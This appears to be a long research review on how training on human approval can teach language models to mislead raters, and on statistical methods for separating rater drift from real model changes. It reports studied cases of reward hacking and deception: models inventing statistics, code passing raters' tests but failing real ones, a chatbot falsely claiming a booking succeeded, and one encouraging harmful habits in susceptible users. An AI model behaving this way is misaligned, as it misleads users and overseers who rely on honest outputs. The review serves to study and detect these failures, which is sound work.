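Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge the outputs of language models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages, and another wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers knew which outputs were right because three to five people with no time limit had settled the answer to each reading question, and each coding problem came with about 34 tests that a correct program had to pass.

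In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the coding task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

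Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for coding. Raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Training | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers that raters accepted | Verdicts that were mistaken |
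|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Coding, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a drop of 1.8 points for the reading model trained on Arena votes. After the other reading model was trained, raters were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss.

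Between 71 and 90 percent of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters could not have produced these results. Raters did not try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds) than on those written before (540 seconds).

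The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, such as statistics. Before training, it sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other, which raters noticed. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to follow but had fewer of the errors that people look for first. One such program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its layout made the error easy to find.

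In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead. The outputs became more accurate, and the rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

A shift in raters' values can't explain the higher approval. The researchers asked raters only whether an output was correct and paid them more for being right, so a rater who approved a wrong answer had made a mistake by their own standard. The experiment did not vary the time limits, so it is less clear how much they mattered.

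### Training that singled out a few users

When a company trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up votes, some users may reward harmful answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training can do. Language models played the users and rated the chatbot, Llama 3 8B, because repeatedly deploying it to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, then repeated the process.

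In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned the error, and it learned during training to claim that the booking had succeeded. This case closely matches the hidden installation errors that Lang and colleagues analysed mathematically.

In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits, and some rewarded it for encouraging those habits. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the trained chatbot encouraged those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It could distinguish the two groups by their background descriptions, which suggested, for example, that the users who rewarded encouragement were easily convinced or dependent on the chatbot.

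Average approval is a poor way to detect this kind of harm. If 2 percent of users cast 2 percent of the votes, the overall approval rate would rise by only 2 points even if they went from never approving to always approving. A group that small couldn't explain most of the company's ten-point rise, but the company could harm those users without seeing much change in its figures. Standard tests didn't detect the problem either. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same for sycophancy and toxicity after training as before.

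Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training data, but these had little effect on the therapy chatbot even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead began to discourage users from travelling, which would be harder to detect.

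The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to find and exploit weaknesses in simulated users. It can't show how common such weaknesses are among real people, because the researchers built them into the simulation. Paid annotators are harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer, but it can still exploit a weakness that most of them share.

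Both experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Nearly all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, though Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in one with 27 billion. The effects may differ in size in the much more capable models of 2026. Those models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but raters may find the remaining ones harder to spot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second explains the training and testing in more detail.

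The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent information. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

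Before release, the new model did well on most offline tests, in which OpenAI runs a model on stored prompts. It also did well in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare its results with those of the existing version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the good A/B results.

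The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the hidden instructions that steer ChatGPT, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Lambert gives the example of a user who told the model they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet". The model praised them when it should have brought the conversation back to reality.

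The A/B tests were weak evidence that the update was an improvement, because they partly relied on the same kind of thumbs-up votes that OpenAI had used in training. If users wrongly reward agreement in training, they will probably reward it in the tests too. The expert testers applied a different standard, which may be why they noticed something the other tests missed.

This episode is consistent with a model exploiting its raters, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the company changed several things at once. Neither account reports how often users approved of false or harmful answers, or whether they changed their minds after learning about the problem. Some users may have just enjoyed a friendlier chatbot.

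### How people rate agreement

According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters for Anthropic's helpful-harmless training dataset were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful.

Experiments can show whether agreement itself raises ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported their behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

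Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, by 9 percent in the preprint, which covers two of the experiments (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Those who discussed a real conflict with it felt about 25 percent more "in the right" than those who used the other chatbot, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends.

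These people seem to have treated agreement as evidence that they had behaved well. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement had a larger effect on participants who rated the adviser as more objective. A warmer, more human style did not significantly change how right people felt. The experiments did not test whether people would have lowered their ratings if they had learned that the model was built to agree. An online community can also be wrong about a dispute, and nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts.

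Excessive agreement can lower ratings. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering, all responding to personal and work conflicts. People rated neutral or supportive replies higher in quality than critical ones, but their ratings fell when the replies became sycophantic. In most cases, perceived warmth also stopped rising at that point. If users dislike flattery they recognise, training on their approval will probably favour agreement that passes for an honest opinion.

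Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that making a recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, more sycophantic did not make it more popular. They instructed it to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with its normal behaviour. In an automated test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the normal version and 8.7 percent for the strongly sycophantic one.

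Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the four versions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the normal one, and people trusted the objective version less. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the normal version, which was already fairly agreeable. In a separate task, 198 people improved draft emails with a chatbot's help, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between chatbot versions.

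The ratings don't show that these people preferred false answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but collected the ratings after discussions of policy, where no answer was simply correct. Their instructions also changed both the chatbot's tone and its willingness to agree, so people may have accepted its disagreement but disliked its tone. In that case, a more tactful version could be both accurate and popular.

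Warning people about sycophancy may not protect them from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influenced them. If the company added such a label and its chatbot's trust ratings fell, that wouldn't show that users had become harder to mislead.

### Errors in the reward model and errors in the rater

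A model can also get a high reward for answers that people would reject. Let s be the reward model's score for an answer, h the rating that a person would give it, and q its real quality, all on the same scale. The amount by which the reward overstates the answer's quality is

$$s - q = (s - h) + (h - q)$$

The first bracket, s − h, is the reward model's error in predicting people's ratings, and the second, h − q, is the rater's own error. Training exploits the reward model when it increases the first error and exploits the rater when it increases the second.

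In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues studied only the reward model's error. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models to predict its judgments, and then optimized answers for the smaller models' scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, a pattern called over-optimization.

One way to optimize is to write n answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest predicted score. For this method, the gold score follows

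$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, the same quantity that the penalty in RLHF limits. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at 1.00, when the company picks the best of about 150 answers. It falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 answers and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising, so the company would miss the decline if it looked only at that score. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the bracket, and the gold score falls more gradually.

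Gao and colleagues think the fall occurs mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem.

Methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods show the same rise and fall, and that correcting for length did not prevent it and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) builds on both results.

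Averages can hide over-optimization on particular prompts. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, compared answers to the same prompts at successive points in the training of small, GPT-2-sized models. In 3 of 12 settings, the reward rose while an AI judge's score fell on some individual prompts, but never in the averages. Some of these cases may be noise. Under the most aggressive training, the reward rose and the judge's score fell in 37 of 256 comparisons, but the opposite happened in 30.

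New human ratings can correct the reward model's mistakes, but they will repeat mistakes that the raters themselves make. If the reward model favoured gibberish, for example, people will mark it down, and a new reward model can learn from their ratings. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out cases in which raters choose something that only appears to be what they want. The company could begin by showing people answers that the reward model scored highly. If people dislike them, the reward model is at fault, but if people like them, the company still has to check whether the answers are good.

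### When a model's own outputs shape the ratings

Training can reinforce a bias even if raters judge and vote correctly. In RLHF, raters usually compare outputs from the model being trained, so the model's tendencies determine which outputs they can choose between. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can reinforce a bias when votes don't record raters' reasons.

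Suppose a chatbot's most helpful answers also tend to promote a particular brand. Raters choose these answers because they are helpful, but the reward model can't separate the helpfulness from the promotion, so further training makes the chatbot both more helpful and more likely to promote the brand. Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering, meaning that the model influences the preference data in a way that reinforces unwanted behaviour. This definition doesn't require the model to intend that influence.

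Researchers deliberately built models whose better answers contained a bias. In a survey, people chose a biased answer over an unbiased one in 36 percent of the comparisons, and an unbiased answer over a biased one in about 1 percent, because the biased answers were better. After training on such preferences, nearly every answer contained the bias. Biases towards certain products and political views also became stronger. When the biased and unbiased answers were equally good, the bias did not grow.

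Hahm and colleagues did not show that models develop such a link between quality and bias on their own, but a weaker link could arise by accident. If the company's warmest answers were also its most accurate, its reward model could learn to score warm answers higher even if users cared only about accuracy. The company might then conclude that users had come to want a warmer chatbot. Comparing warm and plain versions of equally accurate answers would help separate the two qualities.

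### Signs of exploitation and what can imitate them

The clearest sign of exploitation is that approval rises while checked quality does not, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. But this can also happen when the check leaves out something users value. A chatbot may explain its answers more clearly without getting more of them right. A value shift towards friendliness would also raise approval but not accuracy. The company can reduce the ambiguity by asking some raters only whether an answer is correct.

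A higher acceptance rate for wrong answers is a more specific sign of exploitation, but improvements in the model can cause it too. Suppose the company asks its chatbot a fixed set of questions in January and gets 60 obviously wrong answers and 40 subtly wrong ones. Users reject all the obvious errors and accept half of the subtle ones, so they accept 20 of the 100 wrong answers. By December the company has fixed the obvious errors, and users still accept half of the subtle ones. The acceptance rate has risen from 20 to 50 percent, though users accept the same number of wrong answers. Such improvement doesn't explain Wen and colleagues' results, because the models' accuracy barely changed, so raters approved more wrong answers in total.

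Exploitation should also grow with optimization pressure, which is how strongly training favors approval. Williams and colleagues' chatbots became more extreme as training went on. But real improvement can also grow with training, as the gold score did at first in the over-optimization experiments. To tell the two apart, the company would need to save versions of its chatbot at several stages of training and find the point after which approval keeps rising but checked quality doesn't. Raters should score all the versions in the same week and in random order, because otherwise rater drift could look like an effect of further training.

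If raters approve of outputs because they miss mistakes they could catch, their approval should fall when they have more time or better tools. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In the translation studies, professional translators favoured machine translations less once they could see whole articles. But tools help only if they reveal the relevant error. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code, but some wrong programs passed all the tests the programmers wrote.

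Extra time and tools can also change what raters care about. A rater with a fact-checking tool may pay more attention to accuracy and less to tone, and one who has to study an answer for ten minutes may grow impatient with a friendly introduction they would normally enjoy. Approval of warm answers could then fall even if they contained no errors. The company could test for this by including warm answers it knows to be accurate. If raters with more time mark those down too, they are probably reacting to the style.

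## Using fixed reference items to separate the rater from the model

If the company has kept some of its chatbot's answers from a year ago, it can use them as anchor items and have current raters judge them alongside new ones. A change in the ratings of the stored answers must come from the raters or the rating conditions.

### Splitting a change in approval

Suppose raters approve 70 percent of a model's outputs in 2025. In 2026, they approve 62 percent of the same stored outputs and 74 percent of the current model's outputs. The change in approval then has two parts:

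$$\underbrace{74 - 70}_{\text{raw change: } +4} = \underbrace{(62 - 70)}_{\text{rater drift: } -8} + \underbrace{(74 - 62)}_{\text{gain on a common standard: } +12}$$

The 2026 raters scored the current model's outputs 12 points higher than the old model's. The raw change was only 4 points because these raters were 8 points harsher on outputs that had not changed.

Some of those 12 points may come from better-hidden errors, which only a correctness audit would reveal. With 1,000 votes on each set of outputs, the 8-point drift has a margin of error of about 4 points.

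The 12-point gain describes how the 2026 raters see the two models. To claim that the 2025 raters would have seen the same gain, the company must assume that drift is equal across items. The 2025 raters would then have approved 82 percent of the current outputs, 8 points more than the 2026 raters did. Equal drift in percentage points can't hold near the top of the scale, because nobody can approve more than 100 percent. If the company assumes equal drift in log-odds instead, the estimate for the 2025 raters is 80 percent.

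The assumption fails if raters tire of one style only. Suppose half the stored outputs are warm and half are plain.

| Stored outputs | Approval in 2025 | Approval in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 80% | 64% |
| Plain | 60% | 60% |
| All | 70% | 62% |

If the current model writes only plain answers, the drift doesn't affect its ratings. The 2025 raters would also have approved 74 percent of its answers, a gain of 4 points by their standard. If it writes only warm answers, the 2025 raters would have approved 90 percent, a gain of 20 points. By the 2026 raters' standard, the gain is 12 points in both cases.

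The company should therefore measure drift separately for each style, with enough anchors of each. Old anchors may not resemble a style that first appeared this year, so the company also needs to store new outputs every year and link each year to the next. Errors accumulate across these links. If each yearly link has an independent margin of error of 4 points, four links together have a margin of about 8.

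Evidence is mixed on whether ratings drift equally across items. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists rated research ideas in two waves, and between the waves the researchers tuned an AI system to the first ratings. The researchers also repeated a human-written idea to check whether the scientists' judgment had changed. The scientists' ratings of that idea did change, and ratings of highly rated ideas did not drift differently from ratings of poorly rated ones.

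Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on students' results was less than one point on scales that spanned at least 432 points.

### Testing the correction on Arena

Chen and colleagues tested this kind of correction on Arena, where voters increasingly rejected both answers from frozen (unchanged) models. They used the eighteen frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how much voters' harshness changed from month to month, using only votes on pairs of other frozen models. They then subtracted these estimates from the votes on the model's own pairs and measured the remaining trend.

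Before the correction, the rejection rate on a model's own pairs rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. The rise was significant for seventeen of the eighteen models, so someone who tracked only one of those models could have concluded that it was getting worse. After the correction, the average trend was 0.19 points a month.

The lower average is not strong evidence by itself, because models that drifted faster than the rest would partly cancel out those that drifted more slowly. The individual results are more informative. Fourteen models had no significant trend left, while three still had a significant upward trend and one had a downward trend. For most models, then, votes on other models were a good guide to the drift.

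This supports the assumption of equal drift across models, but drift could still differ between styles. Because the frozen models also answered new prompts each month, Chen and colleagues consider fixed pairs of prompts and answers a stricter anchor. They advise platforms to report current approval next to the corrected figure, because users' needs may really have risen.

### Re-scoring old exam answers

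Educational testing has a similar problem, because different people score pupils' written answers in different years. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of US pupils, requires trend scoring before it measures long-term change in science. According to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the scoring software shows current scorers a pool of answers from an earlier assessment, and staff compare the new scores with the old ones. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers reading answers from 2012 that scorers marked again eight years later, in 2020.

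Scorers disagree with one another even within a year, so NAEP uses that disagreement as the benchmark for comparing scoring between years. NCES expects agreement between years to be within 8 percent of the earlier agreement between scorers for questions worth two or three points, and within 10 percent for those worth four to six.

A company that copied only this check could miss a large drift. Suppose two raters in 2025 agree on 79 percent of outputs. When the same outputs are rated again in 2026, 16 percent lose approval and 8 percent gain it. Agreement with the old verdicts is 76 percent, well within the tolerance, but approval has fallen by 8 percentage points. The company also has to compare average ratings.

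NAEP also trains its scorers to follow a written guide, and tests them on answers with known scores before they mark the more complex questions. Drift in their scoring is an error because the guide defines a good answer. A company can also treat drift among its paid annotators as an error if its instructions haven't changed. Ordinary users have no guide, so the company may want to learn from drift in their ratings.

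A change of format can make old scores useless as a reference. NCES does not compare results from the 2011 writing test with those from earlier years because pupils took it on computers for the first time. If the company redesigns its rating page, it should have people rate the anchors on both versions at the same time.

The choice of old outputs can also make raters' standards appear to drift when they haven't. Because raters are inconsistent, some outputs won approval in 2025 partly by luck. Suppose standards don't change and overall approval stays at 70 percent, but on a second rating people approve 85 percent of the outputs approved the first time and 35 percent of those rejected. If the company re-rates equal numbers of approved and rejected outputs, approval appears to rise from 50 to 60 percent. If it has stored only approved outputs, approval appears to fall from 100 to 85 percent.

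Donoghue and Sgammato simulated exam scoring to study this problem in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (2025). Ordinary statistical tests reported drift far too often when the re-scored sample had equal numbers of each original score, but worked well when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original assessment.

A second remedy works for either kind of sample, but requires some answers to be scored twice in the first year. Researchers then compare the later scores with those second scores, separately for each original score. In the example, the company would take outputs that were approved the first time and compare how often other raters approved them in 2025 and in 2026. If the figures were 85 and 77 percent, the real drift for those outputs would be −8 points. In the simulations, this method's false alarm rate averaged about 1 to 2 percent.

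### Estimating how strict each rater is

When raters join and leave during the year, the company also needs to know how strict each one is. Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, estimate this from the scores. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to ratings of summaries on a five-point scale:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

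Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, and δ reflects how hard it is to score well on the criterion being judged, such as fluency. The threshold τ reflects how hard it is to move from score c to the next one up. If θ is 1 and δ and τ are both 0, a rater with a severity of 0 is 2.7 times as likely to give the higher score as the lower one. A rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give either score.

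The model can separate severity from quality only if the raters' work overlaps. If the 2026 raters judge only 2026 outputs, raising the quality of all those outputs and the severity of all those raters by 1 leaves every predicted score the same. Anchors provide this overlap. The company gives each stored output a single quality value for both years. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that severity can drift, so the company estimates it separately for each year.

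A single severity value per rater may not be enough. In their study of an AI interviewer, Zhang and Esposito found that reviewers differed in strictness when judging matters of degree, such as whether a pause was too long, but hardly differed when recording events, such as whether the video froze. A rater might likewise be strict about tone but about average on factual errors. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and having at least one rater work on every batch.

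Severity may also depend on what a rater has just seen. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) allows the quality of one item to affect a rater's severity on the next. For example, an ordinary answer may look worse after a brilliant one. The company should therefore mix its anchors randomly in with the new outputs. If all the anchors came first in 2026 but not in 2025, the change in order could look like drift.

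### Changes in scale, priorities and meaning

A score of 6 out of 10 may mean different things to two people, or to one person in different years. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and co-authors proposed *anchoring vignettes* to address this problem in surveys. People rate their own situation, then use the same scale to rate invented people in short descriptions. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in those ratings show how people use the scale. In one example, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. The order reversed when the researchers compared each person's answer with their ratings of the vignettes.

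The company could write a poor, a fair and a good answer to a question and have raters score all three along with the chatbot's answer. Suppose a rater gives them 3, 5 and 8 in 2025, and the chatbot's answer 6. In 2026, the same rater gives them 2, 4 and 7, and the chatbot's answer 5. The chatbot's score has fallen by a point, but its answer still ranks between the fair and good ones.

The method assumes that each rater applies the same scale to the vignettes and to the chatbot, and that everyone understands the vignettes the same way. If raters start ranking the vignettes in a different order, something other than their use of the scale has changed.

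Raters can also disagree about what they are scoring. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A retest can't detect this. Psychologists say a measure has *measurement invariance* if it works the same way for different groups. The company can test for this by treating 2025 and 2026 as two groups.

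To do so, it would ask raters to score stored outputs on several qualities, such as accuracy, completeness and warmth. It would then fit this equation in each year:

$$x_j = \nu_j + \lambda_j\eta + \varepsilon_j$$

The score for quality j is x. The rater's overall opinion of the output is η, which the model estimates from all the scores. The baseline ν is the score when η is zero, λ measures how closely the score follows the overall opinion, and ε is random error. Invariance requires the baselines and the λ values to be the same in both years.

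Health research suggests how to interpret a failure of this test. A patient with a chronic illness may report the same quality of life even after their symptoms get worse. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz called this a *response shift* in 1999 and distinguished changes in a person's internal scale, priorities and concept of quality of life. In 2005, Frans Oort matched these changes to parts of an equation like the one above.

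| What changed | Sign in the equation | Example with stored answers |
|---|---|---|
| The scale | A baseline ν moves | Raters give every answer a lower score for warmth, but warmth matters as much to them as before |
| Priorities | A λ value grows or shrinks | Warmth was a small part of a good answer and is now a large part |
| Meanings | A λ value appears or disappears | Warmth had nothing to do with whether an answer was good, and now it does |

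If only the scale has changed, the company has little reason to change the chatbot's style. A change in priorities could be a value shift, and a change in meanings could reflect a norm formed through use, though the scores can't confirm either. Distinguishing the last two rows also takes some judgment, since a λ that rises from 0.05 to 0.4 could belong in either.

Anchors make this analysis easier for AI outputs than for patients, because a stored answer stays the same between two surveys, while a patient's health may change. The company still has to assume that raters judge some qualities the same way in both years, because otherwise it has no fixed point for comparing the others. It should also expect some spillover between scores, since raters who like an answer may rate it higher on every quality.

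### Hidden repeats during a study

A long rating task can change the raters. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the phrase "rather than", which was about seven times as common in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase in random order, without knowing which papers they came from, and marked the ones that annoyed them. In each of two batches, 40 of the early items appeared again later under new identifiers.

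One annotator gave 61 of the 80 repeats the same label as before, and the other did so for 67. The first annotator changed three repeats to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else. The second changed two to "annoying" and none from it. These counts are small and show no clear growth in irritation.

Other results suggest that some irritation may have built up. The first annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, and found none of the 2019 uses annoying in the first batch but 4 of 100 in the second. The second annotator's rate for 2026 uses rose from 5.6 percent in the first batch to 10.0 percent in the second, which they labelled on a different day. Repeating items within a batch can't detect a jump between batches, so researchers would need to repeat some items across sessions.

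Random order protects comparisons within a session, because old and new items are equally likely to come up when an annotator is irritable. It doesn't help if raters tire of a particular phrase or style, since they will then become harsher only on outputs that contain it. The company should therefore include hidden repeats both with and without the style it is studying.

Rating anchors one at a time can also miss annoyance caused by repetition. Each annotator disliked only about one in ten of the 2026 uses, but Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that about half of the 2026 papers contain at least one use that would annoy a given annotator. They suggest that training may encourage the phrase because people who choose between single responses don't experience the annoyance it causes over a whole text. To detect this annoyance, the company could store whole conversations, or a week of answers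 to one user, and have people rate those again.

### Which features raters reward

Arena's style control tracks features that researchers choose in advance, such as length and bold type. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a method that finds the features automatically. It has three steps:

1. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair.
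2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, for example "uses emojis". A second model labels other pairs using that description, and the researchers drop descriptions that don't match the feature well enough.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature affects the odds that people choose an answer, after accounting for length.

On Arena, Markdown formatting such as headings and lists raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. But in Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests did 14 points worse. Across seven datasets, features like these achieved 67 percent of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices.

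To look for drift, the company could learn one list of features from all its votes, so that each feature means the same thing in every period, then run the regression separately for each period. If encouragement raised an answer's win rate by 5 points in 2025 and 12 points in 2026, raters might have come to value encouragement more.

A feature's effect can be measured only if the two answers differ in that feature in some pairs. If every current answer is encouraging, the company can't tell from the votes whether raters prefer encouragement. The company also has to keep the source of its ratings the same, because switching sources could look like a change in taste. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures similar traits, reports that annotators favoured politeness in two datasets, with strengths of 0.14 and 0.15, but barely in general Arena data (0.01).

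Movva and colleagues also caution that the effects are correlations. But if people vote on the same stored pairs in both years, the company can rule out that encouraging answers won more often because they had become more accurate.

Sometimes nobody has rated the old items again. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026), which analyses 124,000 reviews for the machine learning conference ICLR, addresses this by keeping the rater fixed. A machine rater that never changes scores papers from every year. The researchers estimate each text feature's weight in the human scores and in the machine's scores, year by year. The machine's weight can change only because the papers changed, so they subtract its change from the human one:

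$$\text{preference drift} = \Delta\beta_{\text{human}} - \Delta\beta_{\text{machine}}$$

Suppose the weight of complex vocabulary rises from 0.10 to 0.25 in the human scores and from 0.20 to 0.25 in the machine scores. The estimated drift in reviewers' preferences is then 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10.

The subtraction assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a change in the papers affects human and machine scores equally. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used many-facet Rasch models to compare nine language models with people who had rated hate speech. The language models differed from people in severity, in how they used the scale, and in how much question order and the targeted group's identity affected their ratings. The company could check a machine rater by having people judge a few hundred stored outputs again and comparing the two estimates of drift.

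### What caused the drift, and whether raters endorse it

Suppose approval of the anchors fell by 8 points, entirely because of warm answers, as in the earlier table. Users may have grown tired of warm answers after reading so many. News stories about flattering chatbots may have put them off, even if they rarely used one. Or they may have followed friendly but bad advice and learned not to trust the tone. The anchors would get the same ratings in all three cases, although in the second the company's chatbot might have had no part in the change.

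More anchors would make the estimate of drift more precise, but they wouldn't show which of these happened. Finding that out would require randomly assigning people to different chatbots. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* suggests that seeing AI-generated ideas may have changed the scientists' baseline for judging the human idea, but leaves the cause for future work.

Even knowing why the ratings changed would not settle whether the new ones are better. Users who have tired of warmth may be glad that they no longer fall for it, or they may regret losing patience with a kind answer. The ICLR study has the same limit, since its method can detect a change in what reviewers reward but can't establish whether the change is an improvement. The company accepts the raters' new standard if it trains on the 2026 ratings as they stand, and treats the change as an error if it adjusts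 them to match 2025. It can calculate the size of that adjustment from the anchors, but it needs other grounds for deciding whether to make it.

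## Checking ratings against facts, consequences and second thoughts

The company needs evidence from outside the ratings to decide whether to accept its raters' new standard. It can check the outputs against known facts, ask people to rate advice again after they have seen its results, or tell them what may have swayed them and see whether they change their minds. It can also compare people who have used chatbots different amounts, to help show whether chatbots caused the change.

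### Approval of right and wrong outputs

An audit compares ratings with verified answers. In the company's anchor test, raters in 2026 approved 62 percent of the stored outputs and 74 percent of the current model's. Fact-checkers could then verify the answers in both sets.

| | Stored outputs | Current outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 80% |
| Approval of correct outputs | 68% | 79% |
| Approval of wrong outputs | 30% | 55% |
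| Right–wrong approval gap | 38 points | 24 points |
| Wrong outputs approved, per 100 outputs | 4.5 | 11 |

The current model is more popular but less accurate. The gap between approval rates for its right and wrong answers has also fallen, from 38 points to 24, so raters are worse at telling them apart. Rater drift can't explain the smaller gap, because the same raters judged both sets of answers in the same year.

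Part of the 12-point gain in approval therefore comes from errors that raters miss. Out of every 100 outputs, raters approve 5.4 more correct ones and 6.5 more wrong ones. Some of those 6.5 may have nothing to do with hidden errors. Approval of correct outputs also rose by 11 points, so something about the new outputs may appeal to raters whether or not the content is right. An equal rise would have taken approval of wrong outputs from 30 to 41 percent, but it reached 55 percent. The extra 14 points suggest that the errors have become harder to spot.

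Fixing the most obvious errors would also raise the share of wrong outputs that raters approve, but it wouldn't more than double the number of wrong outputs they approve. Chance is harder to rule out, since with 1,000 votes on each set, the 14-point fall in the gap has a margin of error of about 11 points. The margin is that wide mainly because there are so few wrong outputs, so the company should have people rate more of them.

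An audit also has to include situations where a model goes wrong. Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and all four got 53 or 54 percent right on a general-knowledge test with neutral questions. An audit using only such questions would have missed the wide differences that appeared when a simulated user pressured the models.

### When experts judge again

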